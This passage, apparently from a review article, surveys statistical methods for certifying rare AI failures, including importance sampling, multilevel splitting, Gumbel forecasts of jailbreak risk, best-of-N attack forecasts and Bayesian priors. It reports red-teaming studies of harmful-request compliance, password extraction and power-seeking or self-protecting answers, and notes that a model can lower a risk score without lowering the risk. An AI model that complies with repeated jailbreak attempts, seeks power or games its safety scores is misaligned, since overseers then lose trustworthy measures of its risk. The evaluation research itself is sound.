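On some problems, a single parameter value accounted for most of a model's failures. In a problem about the ratio of sugar to water in coffee, 86% of Qwen's failures came when the number for water was 1, because the model introduced an irrelevant conversion from cups to teaspoons. In a juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about growing fruit, 81% of Gemini's failures came when an area was 35, and its recurring mistakes included miscalculating 35 × 43.

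Kim and colleagues learned Q with the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in the 1990s. Q starts equal to P. In each of ten rounds, the tester draws a batch of problems from Q, runs the model and keeps the problems it failed. For each parameter, the tester calculates each value's share of those failures, weighting each failure by P/Q. Q then moves a tenth of the way towards these shares, so a value like 2/7 comes up more often in the next round.

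After the last round, the tester mixes P back in so that 10%, 30% or 50% of the draws come from P. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. If the share of draws from P is a, no weight can exceed 1/a, which limits how far one unexpected failure can move the estimate.

Savings here mean the number of random trials divided by the number of trials with Q, including those spent learning Q, for a 99% interval of the same width. With the longest votes and 10% of P in the mixture, the results were:

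| Model | Answers per vote | Problems with results, of 9 | Smallest saving | Median saving | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16 | 8 | 1.2 times | 6.1 times | 17 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 5 | 2.7 times | 3.6 times | 4.6 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 16 | 4 | none | 8.4 times | 156 times |

The median saving over all 17 results is 4.6 times. The saving of 156 times comes from Gemini's fruit problem with 16 answers per vote, but the saving on the same problem was only 1.06 times with four answers per vote. Votes over more answers filter out random slips and leave the systematic errors that Q can learn. The method may therefore help less with single answers, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and most users get a single answer.

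The narrower intervals separate models that score similarly on ordinary benchmarks. On the fish problem, gpt-oss failed on 0.025% of versions, Gemini on 0.033% and Qwen on 0.061%.

The savings are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers resampled 16 to 40 stored answers per version instead of running the models again. For each result, they chose the best combination of batch size and test length in hindsight, which a tester could not do in advance. They also tested only small models, whose error rates they could measure to within about 1% of the true value when those rates were between 0.01% and 0.1%. Five nines, or 99.999% accuracy, means an error rate of 0.001%, which is below that range.

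A larger obstacle is that the method needs failures to learn from. Ten of the 27 combinations of model and problem are missing from the table because the model failed too rarely or not at all. For the combinations with no failures in a million trials, Kim and colleagues could report only the plain upper limit, 5.3 in a million at 99% confidence. Since Q starts out as P, the first rounds find failures no faster than random testing. If the failure rate is one in a million, ten rounds of 100,000 problems have a 37% chance of finding none, in which case Q never changes.

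The method also relies on inputs with few parameters and a known distribution P. The probability that a user will send a particular chat message is unknown, so a tester needs a model of the traffic to compute P/Q for ordinary conversations.

### Rare replies to a single query

The probability of an output is easier to find, because a language model computes the probability of each token as it generates text. A tester can therefore fix one query and apply importance sampling to the replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this for the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak.

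They first sampled five models 10,000 times on each request. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The grader's false alarms may explain part of these increases, since more samples give it more chances to flag a harmless reply.

To avoid so many samples, Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model to serve as Q. They used activation steering, which meant averaging the model's internal activations over safe and unsafe examples, then adding the difference to the activations while the model generated text. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they mixed some of the original's probability into that of each token, and the original model can generate the rest of the reply after the first few tokens. They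 used the cross-entropy method to tune the steering strength and these two adjustments. They then weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

The results matched brute-force estimates but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. This comparison is weak at such low rates, though, because each brute-force estimate used only 10,000 samples, in which a reply with that probability appears once on average and not at all 37% of the time.

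A precise estimate for one query is also a poor guide to similar queries. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a deployment estimate needs a way to extrapolate across queries.

Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. They retrained a copy of the model, rather than steering it, to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for differing too much from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities, calculated independently, were as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million that depended on which tokens appeared, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, with training included.

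Those estimates are still rough. With 128 samples of GPT-2 Small, a model of about 120 million parameters, 95% of repeated estimates for these events were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 10⁻⁹ from one of 10⁻⁶, but not to certify a rate. The largest model in the study had about 2.6 billion parameters. Both this method and steering need access to the model's internals, so an outside tester could use them only on open models.

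### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting uses information about how close each trial came to failing, which a tester may have even without knowing which inputs to favour. According to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015), the method dates from the 1950s, like importance sampling, and has the advantage of leaving the model under study unchanged.

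Suppose each trial gets a score s, and a failure is a score of at least τ. The tester sets intermediate levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K = τ, with L₀ low enough for every trial to pass. Then

P(s ≥ τ) = ∏ P(s ≥ L_k | s ≥ L_(k−1)), multiplying over k from 1 to K.

The tester runs many trials, keeps those that reach L₁, copies them and varies the copies without letting any fall below L₁. The share of copies that reach L₂ estimates the next factor, and the tester repeats the process for each later level. A one-in-a-million failure can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. With 1,000 independent trials at each step, or 6,000 in all, the estimate has a standard error of about 23%. Random sampling would need more than 18 million trials to match that. In practice, copies resemble the trials they came from, so the real error is larger.

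Splitting suits images because a tester can change an image slightly and measure how much closer a classifier has come to an error. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applied splitting to random perturbations of a network's input. Text is harder because words are discrete, so a tester can't change one by an arbitrarily small amount.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by varying the model's activations instead of its text. The rare event was a given token becoming the model's top choice on a random input, and the score was how far that token was ahead of or behind the strongest other token. The tests covered models of one, two and four layers, and tokens whose probability of being the top choice ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The reference values came from about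 4.3 billion random inputs.

Splitting had smaller errors than the best rival at all three sizes on a measure that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally. The rival did better on a measure that penalized underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate, which is the less dangerous error for a safety certificate. Splitting was also biased, because it sampled activations from a fitted distribution that missed some of the real distribution's extremes.

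*SCARCE* (2026) studies a setting closer to deployment, estimating how often jailbreaks succeed across a large population of users, a small share of whom are adversarial. It learns the score from the hidden states of Llama Guard 3 instead of using a hand-designed one.

Agents pose a harder problem because many of their failures have no natural score. Yang and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no result, such as whether an agent deleted important data, doesn't show which of two harmless runs came closer to failure. The perfect score would be the probability that an unfinished run will end in failure, but at the start of the run this is the failure rate the tester wants to find. Learning a score from past runs requires examples of failure, which are scarce when a system fails once in a million runs.

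The milestone tests of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues resemble splitting with levels written by hand, and they require a dangerous task whose steps are known in advance. For failures without such steps, Yang and colleagues suggest pushing the model towards something the failure requires. If the failure is an agent gaining elevated permissions and deleting data, Q can give more probability to any run that contains a delete command. Most of those runs may be harmless, but that only wastes trials. Favouring a condition that some failures don't meet is worse, because Q may then almost never draw those failures.

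### Failures that Q almost never draws

Suppose the medical assistant also gives dangerous answers to one in 50,000 of its other questions, but the tester still believes that only newborn questions matter. As a precaution, the tester draws half of 20,000 trials from ordinary traffic. There is an 82% chance that these 10,000 trials contain none of the other failures. In that case, the tester reports a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10%, when the true rate is three in 100,000.

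In most of the remaining cases, one such failure appears, and its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 11 in 100,000, nearly four times the true rate. The estimate is right on average only because rare, large overestimates balance frequent underestimates. A tester who runs one test will usually get a figure that is too low but looks precise.

For the rarest tokens in the tests by Parulekar and Liu, importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the token, so its estimate was zero. Yang and colleagues report that a rival method, which searches by making small changes to existing outputs, also found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

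Checking the weights does not solve the problem. Testers commonly treat a few very large weights as a sign that Q fits badly, but the weights come only from trials they ran. In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, Q covered one side of the failure region well and the other badly. Most batches contained no trials from the poorly covered side, so their estimates of D, the distortion in the mix of failures, were far too low. The researchers conclude that testers cannot use observed weights to certify that Q covers unseen failures.

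A certificate that assumes nothing about where the failures lie must hold even if they are all among inputs that are rare or absent under Q. If a defensive mixture draws a share a of its trials from P, no input is more than 1/a times as common in use as in the test. The earlier bound for inputs that are more common in use than in the test then limits the failure rate to 3/(an) after n clean trials. Since an is the number of trials from P, trials aimed at suspected failures do not tighten this bound. Certifying a rate of one in a million this way takes 3 million trials from P, plus any aimed at suspected failures.

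### An upper bound for weighted results

Weighted failures do not follow a binomial distribution, so the Clopper-Pearson method cannot turn them into a bound. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a replacement for robots and vehicles. The team came from the University of California, Berkeley, and DNV, a company that certifies ships and other industrial equipment. Their bound is

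p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3a(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results and β is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. It holds for any finite number of independent trials. The intervals in the arithmetic study, by contrast, rely on a bell-curve approximation.

With a risk of 5% and no failures, the bound reduces to about 8.6/(an), nearly three times the rule of three even when a is close to 1. Certifying a limit p0 with this bound therefore takes at least 8.6/p0 trials. The bound helps when the true rate is close to the limit. For a system that fails at 90% of p0, a plain test with an 80% chance of passing needs about 600/p0 trials, while the weighted bound needs about 100/p0 if Q picks out the failures almost perfectly.

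In one of the team's simulations, a car had to brake behind another without hitting it. The team used a simple model that assumed hard braking to mark a set of starting distances and speeds as safe, then tested that set with gentler braking. The cars collided in about 0.85% of cases, nearly all of which started close to the edge of the set. The gap between the weighted bound and this rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trials, while the gap for the plain bound shrank in proportion to 1/√n.

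The gain was smaller for a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million trials, 15% of them aimed at the suspected region, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the plain bound was 1.43%. The true rate was about 1.37%. Some failures fell outside the learned region, so the ordinary draws were needed. Both systems failed about once in 100 trials, far above the failure rates that a large AI deployment has to rule out.

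DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* lists the assumptions behind such a bound. The simulator must resemble the real system, the distribution of operating conditions must be right, and the statistical conditions must hold. DNV regards the bound as one part of a wider safety case, in which others can challenge each assumption.

### Ruling out failure by proof

In Ray and Thakkar's safety-monitor example, a solver proved most inputs safe and the tester sampled only the rest. If a proof covers all but a share u of real inputs, the overall failure rate is u times the rate among the unproved inputs, so the tester needs only about 3u/p0 failure-free trials drawn from those inputs.

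Ray and Thakkar work this out for ordinary software with a limit of one failure in a billion runs:

| Share of inputs that the proof leaves open | Clean runs needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| All (no proof) | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion | none |

These figures come from calculations rather than experiments, and a tester who wants to be able to stop at any time needs somewhat more runs. In experiments, adding proofs to sampling did not always help. On 126 programs from a software verification competition, with a budget of 2,000 runs each, the combined method gave an exact answer for 59. But it did better than plain sampling on only 64 programs and worse on 62. In a separate test, sampling alone also took less work once the failure rate rose above about 1%, because the proofs added work.

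Such proofs do not cover a language model's free text, but a developer can sometimes prove things about the software around the model. Suppose an agent has permission to delete files in only one task in 1,000, and the operating system blocks deletion in the rest. To certify that fewer than one task in a million ends in a wrongful deletion, the tester needs about 3,000 clean trials drawn from tasks with that permission, instead of 3 million drawn from all tasks. The block must be nearly perfect, because wrongful deletions in one blocked task in a million would alone use up almost the whole limit.

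Ray and Thakkar assume that the tester knows the distribution of inputs exactly. A developer would usually estimate u from logs, and the uncertainty in that estimate increases the number of trials needed. If 100 of 100,000 logged tasks had permission to delete, the upper limit on u at 97.5% confidence is about 0.12%. With the other 2.5% of risk assigned to the test itself, the developer needs about 4,500 clean trials instead of 3,000.

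## Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries

A refusal counts as a clean trial whether the model would have answered the request once in 10,000 attempts or once in a trillion. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour when sampled on that query. It is often small but not zero, as Angell and colleagues found when they sampled models thousands of times on the same harmful requests.

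A test with no failures can therefore still show which queries came closest to failing. Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability of every query in a small test, look at how fast the highest values rise with the number of queries, and extend that trend to a deployment hundreds of times larger.

### Measuring a risk that has not shown up

The direct way to measure an elicitation probability is to sample the model on the query many times. At a probability of one in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so testing 1,000 such queries takes about 30 million samples. Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed for each query, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes multilevel splitting as another way to get estimates for this kind of forecast.

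Using token probabilities takes even less compute. The tester writes one harmful reply in advance, and the model computes the probability of each of its tokens. Multiplying these gives the probability that the model produces exactly that reply. This takes a single pass, however small the probability is. But a model can give the same information in many wordings, so the result is only a lower bound on the elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues also used the probability of one key word in the fixed reply, given the words before it. This probability is higher, but it corresponds to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer. Most of their experiments used one of these two measures in place of the elicitation probability.

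### A line through the ten highest scores

A simple trend in the probabilities breaks down. If the highest elicitation probability rises a hundredfold between 100 and 1,000 queries, repeating that step takes it to 1% at 10,000 queries, 100% at 100,000 and an impossible 10,000% at a million. Jones and colleagues avoid this by converting each probability p into an elicitation score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

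which has no upper or lower limit. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has −1.53 and 50% has 0.37.

The shape of the trend comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the ordinary values look like. One type is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a high value x is about e^(−(x−μ)/β), where μ and β set its position and spread. The logarithm of that chance falls in a straight line as x rises. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, this means that for high scores

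ln S = A − Bψ,

where A and B are constants to estimate from the test.

Extreme value theory does not determine which of the three types applies. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct text. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is a crude search for one that makes a harmful text probable, so ln(−ln p) might also fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries. This argument is suggestive at best, and the case for the method depends on its results.

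To fit the line, the tester ranks the n test queries by score, treats the i-th highest as the score that a share i/n of queries exceeds, and runs an ordinary regression through the top ten. Setting S to 1/N then gives the score that one deployment query in N should exceed:

ψ(N) = (A + ln N)/B.

In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten points cover queries as rare as one in 100 to one in 1,000, so the line is fitted over one factor of ten. A forecast for a day with 100 million queries extends that line over five more factors of ten.

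### A worked forecast

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the extrapolation is a straight line in ψ, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces −ln p by a third of its current value.

| Queries (N) | −ln p of the riskiest query | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Chance that any of the N queries fails |
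|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% | 74% |
| 100 million | 1.2 | 30% | effectively 100% |

The last two columns show different risks. Jones and colleagues call the highest elicitation probability among N queries the worst-query risk, which is roughly the success rate of the strongest attack anyone happens to send. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the N queries produces a failure when each gets one reply. It is higher because small probabilities add up.

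If the line in the example holds at every level, the average failure rate is about 1.3 in a million, or 130 failures a day at 100 million queries. More than 90% of that average comes from queries riskier than any in the test. Certifying the same rate would take about 2.3 million trials with no failures. The forecast uses only 1,000 queries, but measuring each one with 30,000 samples would take 30 million samples, far more than certification needs. The method saves compute only when elicitation probabilities take little compute to measure.

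The forecast is also sensitive to the test results. If the highest value among the 1,000 queries had been 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 18%, and at 10⁻⁵ it would be 0.03%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it somewhat more stable, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts depend on which queries happen to be in the test.

### How accurate the forecasts were

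The main experiments covered questions about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers removed any that already contained the key word of the answer. They split the rest into small test sets and large deployment sets, and compared each forecast with the result on the deployment set. For worst-query risk, the test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries and the deployment sets had 10,000 to 90,000. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each, meaning the version before chat training.

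The baseline, called log-normal, fits a bell curve to all the scores, so it forecasts from typical queries, while the Gumbel method uses only the riskiest. The table gives the typical forecast error as a factor, converted from the average error on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | about 50 times | about 240 times |
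| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | about 6 times | about 4,500 times |
| Chance that any query fails | about 20 times | about 330 times |

The baseline is least accurate when estimating the share of queries above a threshold, because a modest error in a high score produces a huge error in the estimated rarity of that score.

The Gumbel forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average miss, a factor of about 50, covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the typical miss from a factor of about 140 to about 20. Jones and colleagues highlight in their summary the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of which were within a factor of ten.

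For safety, the direction of an estimation error matters as much as its size. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, and the baseline's underestimates tended to be larger.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers used repeated sampling instead of fixed replies. They sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 to 500 times on each of 10,000 queries and counted any reply that contained the key word. Forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that no deployment query would be riskier than the riskiest test query. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but some deployment query did, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three times in four. However, these probabilities were high enough to measure with a few hundred samples, so this was an easier problem than forecasting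 from values like 10⁻⁶.

Jones and colleagues also varied the instructions that developers give a model, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to pick a power-seeking or self-protecting answer to multiple-choice questions. Their estimates of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the baseline. When they combined the results of ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to invented multiple-choice questions may be weak evidence of what a model does in open-ended use.

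The forecasts may be more dependable for choosing between options than for estimating a risk. A tester with a fixed budget can have a cheap model write many attacks or an expensive one write fewer. The forecasts were right about which option was better in 63% of 223 such choices, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. Where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

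### Predicting the effect of repeated attempts

An attacker can also send the same request repeatedly until the model complies. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test with n attempts per request to forecast how many requests will succeed at least once in a larger number of attempts, N. The experiments used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, three attack methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini) and two graders.

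The obvious way to estimate a request's chance of succeeding at least once in N attempts is to compute 1 − (1 − r)^N, where r is its observed success rate. This gives zero for any request that had no successes in 100 attempts, however large N is, which is the same mistake as inferring a failure rate of zero from a test with no failures. When Feng and colleagues used this method to forecast 1,000 attempts from 100, the results were off by 12.04 percentage points on average.

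Their own method assumes that the success probabilities of the requests follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, as in the beta-binomial model. The share of requests that still hold out after N attempts is then approximately

(share holding out after n attempts) × (n/N)^a.

If all of the first 100 attempts fail on 40% of requests and a is 0.2, all of the first 1,000 will fail on about 25%. The parameter a is small, and the attacker's progress is slow, when many requests have success probabilities close to zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the same power law from a beta distribution.

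The average error fell to 1.66 points. In the worst case, the method forecast that 82.5% of requests would succeed, and 88.6% did. Feng and colleagues also ran the calculation backwards to forecast how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of requests. They forecast 466 in one case, where the true number was 484, and 382 in another, where it was 320. A test with one attempt per request can rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters in a request worked less often on the first attempt than a model trained to write attacks, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

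These forecasts reach only ten times beyond the data, and the failures were common, with between 72% and 100% of the requests succeeding within 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues' confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in a and assumes that the beta distribution is right. They also warn that a and b are specific to the requests tested and may change with another set.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also use a beta-binomial fit for this problem, and show how extrapolating a straight line from early results can mislead. Suppose the share of requests that have not yet succeeded after N attempts is 0.9/√N + 0.1/N^0.05. This share is 37% after 10 attempts and 17% after 100, and a line through those points on logarithmic scales predicts 3.5% after 10,000. The true figure is 7.2%, because the second term, which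 shrinks slowly and was hard to see at first, makes up most of the total by then. Their model, like that of Feng and colleagues, treats every attempt as an independent draw with a fixed chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues note that this excludes attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's replies.

### Why a forecast is not a certificate

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same generator, with the same instructions. Angell and colleagues made a similar check with 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests, using 30% of them to predict the highest elicitation probability among the other 70%. The predictions were good, but the unseen set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both sets.

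The Gumbel method has worked less well on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to WildChat prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set.

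They trace such errors to three causes. One is sampling noise, which affects every model and tends to push the forecast up, because the riskiest of 1,000 queries is on average rarer than one in 1,000 (about one in 1,800, averaging on a logarithmic scale) and the method treats it as more common than it is. This may be why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were too high more often than too low. Another is curvature. If the scores at the far end of the tail rise faster than a straight line, the forecast is too low, and if they rise more slowly, it is too high.

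The most dangerous error occurs when the test happens to miss a rare kind of query. In the worked example, suppose one query in 20,000 uses a trick that succeeds half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of these, in which case the ten highest scores are unaffected by them. The forecast is still that the riskiest of 100,000 queries has a 1.7% chance of success, when about five of them have a 50% chance. The forecast failure rate is 1.3 in a million, and the true rate is about 26 in a million. At 100 million queries a day, there would be about 2,600 failures a day instead of the forecast 130.

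The rule of three still gives a correct upper bound in this example. If the tester takes one reply to each of the 1,000 queries and sees no failure, the bound is 0.3%, more than 100 times the true rate. The 95% confidence level holds whatever tricks exist, because the 1,000 queries are a random sample of use. Statisticians call this a coverage guarantee, which the Gumbel forecast lacks. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still needed. An interval around the fitted line could allow for noise in the ten points, but it would still depend on the line continuing straight and on the test containing every kind of query that matters.

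Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates how the method could fail, since many lakes in summer have a layer where the temperature drops sharply within a few metres. They extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but nobody has checked a forecast at that scale, because measuring the actual outcome would cost too much.

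*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) observes that searching directly for failures can find extreme ones but does not give their probability under a stated mix of prompts. Jones and colleagues note that a search may also find failures too rare ever to occur in use, or miss common ones because it covered the wrong prompts.

### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's behaviour on common queries carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, a better formula will not make the forecast accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model to make its behaviour easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small test set and a larger deployment set, fit the line to the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the line's error on the deployment set.

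A model can become more predictable by becoming more likely to fail. In a trial run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower the risk of the query in question.

In one experiment, a small language model was given a secret password and told never to reveal it, and each query was an attempt to extract it. About 0.3% of the queries were much stronger attacks than the rest. A test set of 44 queries had an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment set of 891 almost always contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 (nearly eight for the error itself). Ordinary safety training, which lowers the risk of every query, cut the squared error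 by less than a factor of six, although it lowered the highest risk by about as much as the method did.

The advantage was less clear in a simulated maze where an agent had to avoid traps. There the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training to do the task better reduced it by a factor of 15. When the researchers also corrected each forecast using its past errors, the factors were 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training.

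On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the model's replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts it had not trained on.

Training against a risk score can also lower the score without lowering the risk. The password score measured only the first token of the reply, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. If the replies were independent, the trained model's leak rate on those prompts is below about one in 2,700 at 95% confidence.

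The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters. The method also needs risk scores for a deployment-sized set of queries during training, so it is mainly useful when a developer will need many later forecasts from small tests. They tested it only on kinds of query included in training, and the forecast would still not cover a trick that was in neither the training nor the test.

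## Prior evidence and data from early deployment

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how earlier versions behaved or how thoroughly engineers checked it. The rule of three doesn't use this knowledge. Bayesian statistics combines it with the test results, and can also give the probability that the next N queries will all run without a failure.

### The chance that the next N queries are clean

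A Bayesian tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution that states how plausible each failure rate is before the test. Clean trials shift the weight towards low rates. The simplest prior is uniform, meaning that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under this prior, the chance of n clean trials is the average of (1 − p)^n over all values of p, or 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + N clean trials is 1/(n + N + 1). Dividing that by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next N queries are clean after n clean tests:

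(n + 1)/(n + N + 1).

With a uniform prior, a system that has passed n tests has about an even chance of passing n more. For a 95% chance that the next N queries are all clean, it needs the 19N clean tests mentioned earlier, about a third of the 58N in the frequentist calculation. At 100 million queries a day, a 95% chance of one clean day requires 1.9 billion clean tests. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance of a clean first day is about 1 in 100,000.

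When N = 1, the formula is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what causes days and seasons.

### Choosing a prior

The uniform prior implies an average failure rate of 50% before the first test, which no developer believes about a model it is about to release. Other beta distributions put more weight near zero. If the prior has parameters a and b, and a large number n of test queries have all been clean, the chance that the next N queries are also clean is about (n/(n + N))^a.

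| Prior | Chance before testing that p is below 10⁻⁸ | Chance of n more clean trials after n | Clean tests for a 95% chance of N clean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 1 in 100 million | 50% | 19N |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 1 in 16,000 | 71% | 9.3N |
| a = 0.1, b = 1 | 16% | 93% | 1.5N |

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) write in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that some regulatory guidance suggests the Jeffreys prior. They warn that with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor may have chosen only for convenience. In the table, replacing the uniform prior with the last one cuts the test to a thirteenth of its length, and no test result justifies the change.

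A developer who uses the last prior therefore has to explain why there was already a 16% chance that the system fails less than once in 100 million queries. Careful engineering is only limited evidence for such a belief. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives two examples of expensive, heavily checked software that failed far more often than anyone expected. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it.

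### Flight software and one failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced this problem when software took over critical aircraft functions. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of an aircraft type, which engineers interpret as at most one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

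In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so one copy would run for about 1.14 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli noted that the cost of these systems rarely allows more than ten.

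Systems that receive few inputs are easier to test. If a system handled one input a day and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, the same target would take 1.3 years to reach. Flight controls, by contrast, handle ten or more inputs a second. A chat assistant is easier to test than either, because a developer can run thousands of queries at once.

Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing gains in reliability. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less.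 In the military software they studied, the average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

Littlewood and Strigini also derived the even-odds result, using hours instead of queries. If a program has run for a billion hours without a failure, and the tester had no prior information about it, it has an even chance of running for another billion without one. A tester who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000 has to be almost convinced before the test begins that the program is that reliable.

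### Driving to safety

Self-driving cars have a less demanding target, but a test fleet still can't practically drive enough miles to verify it. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculated that showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this would take 275 million miles without a death. This is the rule of three, with each mile as a trial. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

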